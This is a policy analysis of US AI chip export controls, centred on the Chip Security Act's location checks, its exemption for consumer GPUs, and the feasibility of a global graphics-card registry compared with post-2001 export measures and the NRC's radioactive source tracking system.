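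The act would have covered the two pooled training runs of 2026 unevenly, and only where the hardware was outside the United States. In Covenant-72B, it would have covered all the hardware abroad, because every participant used B200s. In Pluralis-8B, it would have covered only the L40S data-centre cards abroad, not the gaming and workstation cards in most of the contributed machines.

The exemption matters less for smuggling than for pooled training. Smugglers moved an estimated 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was as fast as an H100, matching them would take about 1.1 million RTX 5090s, which would be much harder to collect and connect. But the RTX 5090s would cost about $7.4 billion at November's retail price, compared with $18 billion for the data-centre chips at $40,000 each. A crackdown on smuggled data-centre chips could therefore push some buyers towards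 gaming cards, even though these are slower at training large models.

The exemption is still reasonable for a law about smuggling. Exporters ship data-centre GPUs in large orders to companies that BIS can identify, and those companies can run software or admit inspectors. Extending the same duties to gaming cards would impose them on thousands of shops and many private owners, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Nvidia also has not yet sold a gaming card with a built-in way to verify its identity.

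### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) said the case had given the effort new urgency.

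After the committee's vote, the full House did not vote on the act separately. Its supporters instead tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. Congress has passed this bill every year since 1961, which makes it a reliable, though not certain, way to get a smaller measure through. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

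The Business Times reported that by December 2026, criticism of Nvidia from both parties after Huang's Senate testimony had increased support for the export measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved their inclusion shortly before the hearing.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. It includes the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

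The Chip Security Act had not become law by 9 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the defence bill that week. The Senate also had to pass the negotiated text, and the president had to sign it.

The final bill probably keeps the exemption for consumer GPUs. The July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment both allowed for one, the amendment more firmly, and news reports on the negotiated bill don't mention extending its requirements to gaming cards. This evidence is indirect, and negotiators changed other parts of the package. For example, a former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. The final bill's deadlines and audit rules could therefore also differ from those in the June amendment.

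### The case for tracking and the smuggling estimates

Supporters present the act as a way to make existing export controls work. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs to be confident they won't reach the Chinese military. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, urged lawmakers to back the bill as national security legislation in *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026).

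The May 2025 bill also made a commercial argument, suggesting that better checks could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to friendly countries. The June amendment calls for the secretary to recommend such changes. An honest buyer in Malaysia might accept tracking if it meant getting chips sooner. Huizenga has also linked the act to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

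The number of smuggled chips is uncertain, so it is hard to estimate how much smuggling the act could prevent. In 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that middle estimate and the estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined were both correct, smuggling would have more than doubled to over 310,000 chips in 2025. But different researchers made the two estimates from incomplete evidence, so the apparent increase might not be real.

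Individual cases are better documented, but their figures also need careful reading. The Washington Examiner describes an alleged plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, several times the price of any GPU Nvidia sells, so the 600 probably refers to servers with several chips each.

Even the lowest estimate, 10,000 smuggled chips, would justify a cheap check. At $40,000 each, those chips would be worth $400 million, hundreds of times what IAPS expected a ping-based system to cost. Companies would spend more on compliance than the system itself would cost, and nobody knows how many smugglers the checks would stop. The case for checking gaming cards is much weaker, because nobody has produced a comparable estimate of how many reach banned users or how much harm results.

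The Semiconductor Industry Association mainly objects that the technology isn't ready. The later text partly addresses this objection by accepting audits and company statements. Rehman worries about this flexibility because a company might choose the method that is easiest to satisfy and easiest to cheat.

A location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay legally in another country. The defence bill would address this separately by making the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to the former official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. Officials could then compare where a chip was with who was allowed to use it, but they would depend on cloud companies to identify their customers.

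### China's suspicions and Nvidia's objections

Chinese officials reacted to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, its data-centre chip for China. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and told the company to submit evidence about possible backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to get into a chip). Nvidia said its chips had none.

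The timing was awkward for Nvidia because the Trump administration had agreed only that month to let it resume H20 sales. No committee had approved the Chip Security Act, but the proposal was enough to make a foreign regulator question chips that had no tracking feature. China also had other reasons to discourage purchases, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The episode shows that a proposal for tracking can give a government grounds to discourage purchases, though it does not prove that tracking alone would drive customers away.

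Nvidia published its general position on 5 August, in English and Chinese. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a built-in control would create a weakness for hackers to exploit, and cited as a warning the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s while keeping a way to unlock its messages. A researcher soon found a flaw in the design, and the project failed. Reber also rejected comparisons with services that find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

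His argument is strongest against features that could disable a chip. The May 2025 bill required a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips worked, so the concern was reasonable at the time. The June 2026 amendment drops that study and doesn't require a kill switch. A ping can reveal roughly where a chip is but cannot turn it off. But pinging needs software with access to the chip, which an attacker might exploit, so the amendment requires the secretary to examine whether proposed improvements would create new weaknesses.

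Nvidia has since accepted tracking of some of its customers through Fleet Intelligence. It can still consistently oppose kill switches, but a general objection to location software is now harder to defend. Nvidia may still prefer its own programme to a legal mandate because it can choose which customers to check and doesn't have to give the government a permanent record of them.

China's response to the 2026 measures was broader. In July, after reports that the Senate would add all three export bills to the defence bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. Liu also told the United States to stop using trade and technology as political weapons, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The statement did not single out location checks, so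 it is weaker evidence of China's view of tracking than the questioning of Nvidia a year earlier. The other two bills would do China more direct harm because they would cut off chips and equipment altogether.

Friendly governments could also object on privacy grounds. The June amendment requires the secretary to explain how the rules would work in countries that restrict data exports or protect personal information, and to be flexible where those countries' laws require it. The record for data-centre GPUs would mostly contain company names, whereas a record of gaming cards would give an American agency the names of private people in other countries.

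## Export controls after 11 September 2001 compared with a GPU registry

A worldwide registry of gaming cards would require many governments to pass laws and pay people to enforce them. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the largest recent effort of that kind. Within three years, the United States and its partners had introduced new rules on exports, shipping and weapons materials. Most of these added to existing systems, and none created an international record of who owned what. The closest equivalent to a GPU registry from that period is an American database of dangerous radioactive sources. It took more than five years to build and tracks about 77,000 sources, compared with roughly 200 million graphics cards in use.

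### What changed after the attacks

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods abroad, including weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Before 2001, governments used these controls mainly against hostile states. After the 11 September attacks, they also wanted to keep these goods from terrorists.

| Measure | Date | Who takes part | Cost |
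|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement's counter-terrorism aim | December 2001 | 33 countries then, 42 now | No separate budget |
| Container Security Initiative | January 2002 | 58 ports by 2007 | About $140 million in 2006 |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | May 2003 | 11 countries at first, later more than 100 | No budget or staff of its own |
| Wassenaar Arrangement's catch-all statement | December 2003 | 33 countries | No separate budget |
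| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | April 2004 | Binding on all UN members, now 193 | A committee with up to nine experts, plus each country's own costs |
| US aid for foreign export controls | Began before 2001 and grew afterwards | More than 60 countries | About $35 million to $60 million a year in the following decade |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of countries that coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members acted first, changing the group's founding document at a meeting in Vienna on 6–7 December 2001. This was the first such change, according to Boese's *Wassenaar Members Amend Founding Document*. The new paragraph commits members to "continue to prevent" terrorists from acquiring these arms and goods. As the word "continue" suggests, it added no inspections or new list of goods. The research institute SIPRI notes that the Australia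 Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, had already discussed terrorism in October.

The Container Security Initiative changed more in practice. Shipping companies had to send American customs officials details of each container 24 hours before loading it onto a ship bound for the United States. The officials, some of them stationed at foreign ports, picked out suspicious containers, and local officers scanned or opened them. By 2007, the participating ports handled more than 80% of the container cargo going to the United States. But American government auditors found in 2005 that officials had not assessed about a third of the shipments from participating ports, partly because of staff shortages. Strictly speaking, the programme is not an export control, because it protects the United States from dangerous imports.

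Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, countries agree to help each other stop ships and aircraft carrying weapons of mass destruction or parts for them. The initiative has no treaty or headquarters. In October 2003, Germany and Italy diverted a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya's nuclear programme. American officials credited the initiative, although someone who worked at the State Department at the time later said the operation was separate from it. China never joined, partly because it doubted that stopping ships at sea was legal.

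Resolution 1540 had the widest reach. It followed the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology through a private network. The resolution obliges every country to "adopt and enforce appropriate laws" against terrorists and other private groups obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'*, 2022). It also requires them to control exports of related materials. Many countries had no such controls, so the United States paid for training, scanners and help with drafting laws.

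### How a catch-all control works

Under an ordinary export control, an exporter needs a licence for products on a list and can usually ship other products without one. Smugglers can therefore look for products that fall just below the list's limits. A catch-all control closes this gap by requiring a licence even for an unlisted product if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the buyer will put the product to a forbidden use.

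The United States had used catch-all rules for weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s. In December 2003, the Wassenaar members agreed on a narrower version, which covers unlisted dual-use goods going to a country under an arms embargo when the government has told the exporter that the goods may be for military use. At the same meeting, they tightened guidelines on shoulder-launched missiles, the main subject of the Arms Control Association's *Wassenaar Endorses Steps to Deny Terrorists Arms*. The statement on unlisted goods is still in the collection of guidelines published by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018).

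A catch-all rule already applies to some gaming cards. Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American licence for chips that they know will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer partly as a system that can do at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit calculations per second within about 1,200 cubic metres, the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An RTX 5080 is slow enough to ship to China without a licence in most cases. It can do about 56 trillion such calculations per second, so the rule would apply if the buyer was planning to put about 3,550 of them in one hall:

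200,000 ÷ 56.3 ≈ 3,550

This rule works against stockpiling and needs no registry, but the exporter has to know about the buyer's plan, which the buyer could hide. The rule does not address pooled training, in which the cards stay in different buildings.

### How far countries carried out Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 asked each country to report on its measures within six months. By April 2016, 12 years after the resolution was adopted, 17 of the 193 UN members had still not reported, according to the 1540 Committee's *2016 Comprehensive Review*. The committee told the Security Council in March 2023 that eight reports were still missing. Of the 427 reports received by 2016, 331 arrived in the first five years.

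The 1540 Committee also keeps a checklist of 332 possible measures for each country, or 64,076 in total. Its *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) found evidence of 30,632 of them, or 48%. The share ranged from 28% in Africa to 85% in the group that includes Western Europe and the United States.

Export controls were further behind than border controls. This table shows how many countries had each measure in 2011 and in 2016:

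| Measure | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border controls | 163, then 178 | 166, then 179 | 167, then 176 |
| Export-control law | 116, then 137 | 124, then 130 | 113, then 103 |
| List of controlled goods | 79, then 94 | 85, then 108 | 72, then 77 |

The fall in biological export laws is probably a mistake in the source, because countries rarely repeal such laws and every other figure rose. The gap between laws and lists is more informative, because without a list of controlled goods exporters can hardly know when they need a licence. In 2016, 43 more countries had a nuclear export law than had a list of the goods it covered.

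The number of countries with a nuclear list grew by three a year. At that rate, the remaining 99 would take another 33 years to adopt one. The figure of 99 exaggerates the danger, because many of those countries make nothing a nuclear programme could use. But goods can pass through a country that doesn't make them, and smugglers choose routes where controls are weak.

These figures also measure legislation, not enforcement. In the nuclear field, the committee found that most progress was in legislation and that enforcement had not kept up. Its chair described a "steady – albeit slow" increase in measures (Oyarzun Marchesi (2016), in *Briefing of the Security Council*). The committee could visit a country only by invitation and had made 21 visits in five years.

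A GPU registry that depended on every government would probably be adopted just as unevenly. It might not need every government, because fewer countries can provide the money, electricity and cards for a large stockpile than can serve as a route for smuggled parts. But buyers could still get cards in a country with no registry and send them elsewhere.

### Was this an overhaul?

Resolution 1540 overhauled export controls after 2001 by giving many countries their first legal duty to control exports, but American export law had no such overhaul. The United States has worked with its allies on export controls since 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*.

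The main American statute on dual-use exports, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed on 20 August 2001, three weeks before the attacks. President George W. Bush kept the existing rules in force by declaring a national emergency. On 6 September, the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a replacement that would have loosened some controls, but the House never passed it. Presidents then renewed the emergency every year until August 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defence bill. By then, lawmakers were more worried about China acquiring advanced technology than about terrorism.

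The agency that ran the controls did not grow much either. The budget of the Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in April 2002, stayed at around $70 million a year for several years after the attacks.

The Obama administration made a more serious attempt to rebuild the system, starting with a review in August 2009. The State Department kept a list of controlled military goods, and the Commerce Department kept another for dual-use goods. The administration wanted one list and one licensing agency, but got neither because both needed an act of Congress. It did move thousands of less sensitive military parts to the Commerce Department's list from October 2013, so that officials could concentrate on the more dangerous ones. Even this took four years to begin, although only one government was involved and it broadly agreed on the aim.

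The export control system kept working for 17 years on emergency powers, and the biggest reform had little to do with the attacks. Supporters of a GPU registry can take some encouragement from this, since it shows that governments can add a new control without first rebuilding the whole system. But the measures of 2001 to 2004 were quick mainly because they used existing customs officers, licensing offices and police, whereas no office anywhere is responsible for dealing with graphics card owners.

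### The National Source Tracking System

Hospitals and factories use capsules of radioactive material, called sealed sources, to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and check welds. After the attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear materials, worried that terrorists could put such a source in a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. In May 2003, the NRC and the Department of Energy recommended a national system to track the most dangerous sources.

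The result was the National Source Tracking System (NSTS). Under a NRC rule of November 2006, each organisation with a licence for these sources first had to report what it held. The system then follows each source in four steps:

1. The manufacturer or importer registers the source by its serial number.
2. An organisation that sends the source to another reports the transfer.
3. The receiving organisation reports its arrival.
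4. Once a year, every organisation compares its physical stock with the database and corrects any differences.

A source leaves the system when someone exports or disposes of it, or when it has decayed enough to be less dangerous. The NRC reports more than 77,000 tracked sources. There are about 1,300 licensees, so each has around 60 on average.

The database was small but took a long time to build. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of National Source Tracking System Information System Development* (2008) investigated the delays. A 2004 plan allowed 19 months for the work. Congress made the system compulsory in 2005, and the NRC hired a contractor that December. The system opened in December 2008, three years after the contract, more than five and a half years after the recommendation and more than seven years after the attacks.

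Technology caused some of the delay, but the auditors mainly blamed unclear procedures for approving security documents and poor coordination between NRC offices. The delays added about $2.8 million to the cost. Auditors had also warned earlier that the NRC had planned the system using unreliable data from a temporary database (Nextgov's *IG* (2006)).

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) examined how the system worked after it opened. By March 2010, the NRC had committed about $20 million to the main contract. About $9.2 million of that was for development, three times the $3.1 million in the original contract. The NRC had spent another $3.2 million checking users' identities and sending them equipment. The total of about $23 million equals about $300 for each source tracked today, or nearly $18,000 per licensee.

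Much of the trouble came from getting online access, which required users to fill in forms, sign a declaration before a notary and install a card reader. Nearly half of the licensees the auditors surveyed said they had waited two to six months for access. By May 2010, only 41% of licensees had anyone who could use the system online. The rest mostly sent faxes, some of them blank or illegible, and the contractor typed in the data. In December 2009, the contractor entered about 70% of all transactions. The spending limit for the help desk and user support rose by 54% in the first year.

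The records were also incomplete. In a December 2009 report, 19% of transfers had been waiting at least six months for confirmation that the source had arrived. The NRC knew of no lost sources and attributed the gaps to backlogs and data-entry errors. But an official using only the database could not have told whether a source had been stolen or the fax confirming its arrival was late. The auditors concluded that the system "cannot provide 'real time' tracking".

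The audit covers only the first year or so, and some of these problems may have been temporary, but bad data can last. In August 2012, the NRC opened a related database of the licences themselves, which number more than 18,000. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Web-Based Licensing System* (2025) found that most users were satisfied, but that parts of the database still lacked good-quality data after almost 13 years. The NRC had requested $8.9 million for it in the 2025 budget.

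These failures are a bad sign for a GPU registry because the NRC had unusually favourable conditions. Its system's users were professionals who could lose their licences, and the system had to process only about 200 transactions a day. Sales of new graphics cards alone come to about 129,000 a day. If one in ten cards changed hands each year and private owners left 19% of those transfers incomplete, the registry would gain 3.8 million doubtful entries a year.

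Another weakness is that the system tracks categories 1 and 2 on an international danger scale but not category 3, according to Exchange Monitor's report on an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. In 2016, GAO investigators posing as a company obtained a real licence and got two sellers to agree to supply category 3 sources that together would have reached category 2. A GPU registry with a threshold per purchase would have the same weakness, and graphics cards are much easier to buy.

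### The two efforts side by side

The registry column is based on the assumption that the registry covers graphics cards in PCs worldwide and uses signing keys in new cards. The time figures include developing the keys.

| | Export-control measures after 2001 | National Source Tracking System | Consumer GPU registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items tracked | Types of goods, checked when they cross a border | About 77,000 individual sources | About 200 million individual cards |
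| Parties regulated | Exporters, shipping companies and governments | About 1,300 licensees | Manufacturers, shops and millions of private owners |
| Who must agree | Wassenaar members by consensus; the Security Council for Resolution 1540 | Congress, the NRC and the states that license sources | At least the United States, China and the main places that make or resell cards |
| New technology needed | Little beyond cargo scanners and software | A website and login cards | A protected key in every new card, and a program on each PC if cards report themselves |
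| Time | First changes within three months; 48% of Resolution 1540's measures in place after 12 years | More than five and a half years | 11 to 13 years to cover 90% of cards |
| Budget and staff | About $140 million a year for container checks; up to nine UN experts | About $23 million by March 2010; 7.4 full-time NRC staff in 2009, plus contractors | No budget exists; BIS has $235 million for all its work |
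| Results | Many new laws, uneven enforcement, unknown number of attacks prevented | A working database with late and missing entries | None, because nobody has built one |

BIS would be the obvious agency to run an American registry, and the Chip Security Act would already let it keep a record of exported data-centre chips. Its budget has grown much faster in the last few years than it did after 2001. The figures below are for American fiscal years, which start in October:

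| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $191 million | Enacted |
| 2026 | $303 million | Proposed in a House bill |
| 2026 | $235 million | Enacted |
| 2027 | $450 million | Requested by BIS |
| 2027 | $414.2 million | Proposed in a Senate bill |

*House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) gives the figures for 2025 and the House bill, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the enacted figure for 2026, and *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee) gives the latest proposal. BIS wants the extra money mainly for enforcement. The request would bring the agency to 1,077 positions and pay for 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg).

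The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions. He asked for $301 million and 669 positions, and said the unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger". Kessler had a reason to describe a shortage because he was asking for money, but BIS did have only 25 enforcement officials abroad to check exports to the whole world.

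Those 25 officials could probably manage a registry of data-centre chips. CNAS's plan would need about 460 inspections a year, or 18 per official. For gaming cards, detecting a missing group of 1,900 could take about 121,000 inspections in each round, or 4,840 per official. If Congress paid for the 65 overseas officials that Kessler requested, each would have about 1,860 cards to inspect.

BIS's entire 2026 budget comes to about $1.18 for each of the world's 200 million graphics cards, and its 2027 request to $2.25. An automated registry might cost less than that per card, but sending a single letter to an owner who hadn't registered would use up much of the amount available for that card. BIS also has to use the same budget to control machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and everything else on its list.

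BIS's enforcement methods suit big companies better than private owners. Its fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, Kessler said. He listed three recent settlements with large firms that totaled $383 million, including $252 million from the equipment maker Applied Materials. A company that pays or fears such a fine has good reason to check its customers. This approach would not work for a registry of gamers, because the fines would have to be small and collecting them would often cost more than they brought in.

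### What is easier for GPUs

GPUs come from far fewer companies and factories than the goods that governments tried to control after 2001. Thousands of factories make ordinary chemicals, pumps and machine parts that could also help a weapons programme, and no government has a complete list of new pumps. Three American companies design nearly all the GPUs on graphics cards, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. A government could therefore get a complete list of new GPUs from a handful of companies.

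A GPU with a protected key could also identify itself to a registry, so nobody would have to copy down its serial number. Radioactive sources can't do this, so the NRC depends on people to type or fax every change. Automatic identification would prevent many of the kinds of mistakes found in the NRC's records, though it would not show who owned the card. It would also require new hardware in a mass-market product, which no government required for the goods it controlled after 2001.

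The early measures also show that a few countries can start without waiting for the rest. The United States began the Container Security Initiative by using its power over its own imports, and the initiative spread because foreign ports wanted to keep their American trade. The United States could similarly require Nvidia, AMD and Intel to register every card they sell, wherever the buyer lives, which would give it records of first sales from much of the world without a treaty. Those records would not cover later owners unless other governments helped.

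### What is harder for GPUs

Radioactive sources were already under licence when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to track them. It knew who was allowed to have them, and it could inspect those organisations and withdraw their licences. People don't need a licence to buy a graphics card, and most buy one for entertainment or work that no government wants to stop. A registry would first have to impose a legal duty to register on millions of people who are not suspected of wrongdoing.

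Export controls apply to future shipments, so a new rule can take effect within weeks without anyone searching for goods sold years earlier. A GPU registry that left out older cards would at first miss most of the cards in use. The NRC also had to enrol existing radioactive sources, but it could order 1,300 known licensees to list theirs by a fixed date.

China is the hardest case because it is a large market for graphics cards and its factories assemble many of the cards that carry Nvidia's chips. TSMC makes the chips, so Nvidia could record each chip's key before the chip reached China. Nvidia would still need Chinese assemblers and shops to help link each chip to a finished card and a buyer, and the Chinese government could forbid them to share that information.

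China also has its own consumer GPU makers:

- **Moore Threads** is the best known. A former head of Nvidia's Chinese business founded it in 2020, and it began selling a gaming card called the MTT S80 in 2022. The United States put the company on its Entity List, a list of buyers that need a special licence for American technology, in October 2023. It raised about $1.1 billion when it joined the Shanghai stock market in December 2025, and announced a new generation of gaming chips later that month.
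- **Lisuan Technology** presented a gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory, the 7G106, in July 2025. Its published tests put the card close to Nvidia's RTX 4060, a mid-range model from 2023.
- **Jingjia Micro** started with graphics chips for military aircraft and later made some for office PCs. It has been on the Entity List since December 2021.

These companies are still far behind Nvidia. The MTT S80 is rated at 14.4 trillion 32-bit calculations per second and the RTX 5090 at about 105 trillion, so on paper it would take about seven MTT S80s to match one RTX 5090. Their software is also less mature, and reviewers found that the MTT S80 ran many games much more slowly than expected from its specifications. Anyone collecting cards for AI today would prefer Nvidia's.

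That could change, partly because of the controls themselves. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress values coordinating export controls with allies mainly because it prevents buyers from getting the same goods elsewhere and stops American companies from losing sales to foreign rivals. A registry that covered only American designs would have neither benefit in China. If Chinese gamers disliked being on a foreign list, some would buy from Moore Threads or Lisuan, giving those companies more money to improve their chips. China would probably encourage the switch, since it questioned Nvidia about tracking features before any American law required them.

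A registry that China did not join could still limit how many Nvidia cards went there. But it could not show how many GPUs China had, which would matter for a treaty with China.

### Where the comparison fails

The measures after 2001 targeted groups that no government openly defended. China voted for Resolution 1540, which passed unanimously, after negotiators removed language about stopping ships. Under a treaty on AI chips, the United States and China would be checking each other, and both want a strong AI industry. The consensus after the attacks is therefore poor evidence that the two countries would agree on a GPU registry, though it is better evidence of how slowly countries act even when they agree.

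The comparison also exaggerates the difficulty of registering 200 million objects rather than 77,000. American states register more than 280 million vehicles, most of them in private hands. They can do this because drivers need number plates, police can see the plates, and fees pay for the work. A graphics card has no number plate and never has to leave the house, which is a bigger problem for a registry than the number of entries.

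The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs to account for every radioactive source because one stolen source can contaminate a neighbourhood, whereas a single missing graphics card is harmless. A GPU registry could therefore tolerate millions of random errors if it reliably revealed large groups of cards, but the errors would also make those groups harder to detect.

Radioactive sources become less dangerous with age at a known rate. The threshold for category 1 is 100 times the threshold for category 2, so a source at the category 1 threshold has to halve in strength about 6.6 times to reach the category 2 threshold. Cobalt-60, which hospitals use in cancer treatment, halves every 5.3 years, so this takes about 35 years. Iridium-192, which engineers use to check welds, takes about 16 months. Once a source falls below the category 2 threshold, the NRC can stop tracking it.

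A graphics card keeps nearly the same speed until it breaks. If the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, as the MIRI draft treaty assumes, an old card becomes more useful for training over time. A GPU registry would therefore have no natural date for removing a working card, and might have to add models that officials once considered too weak to matter.
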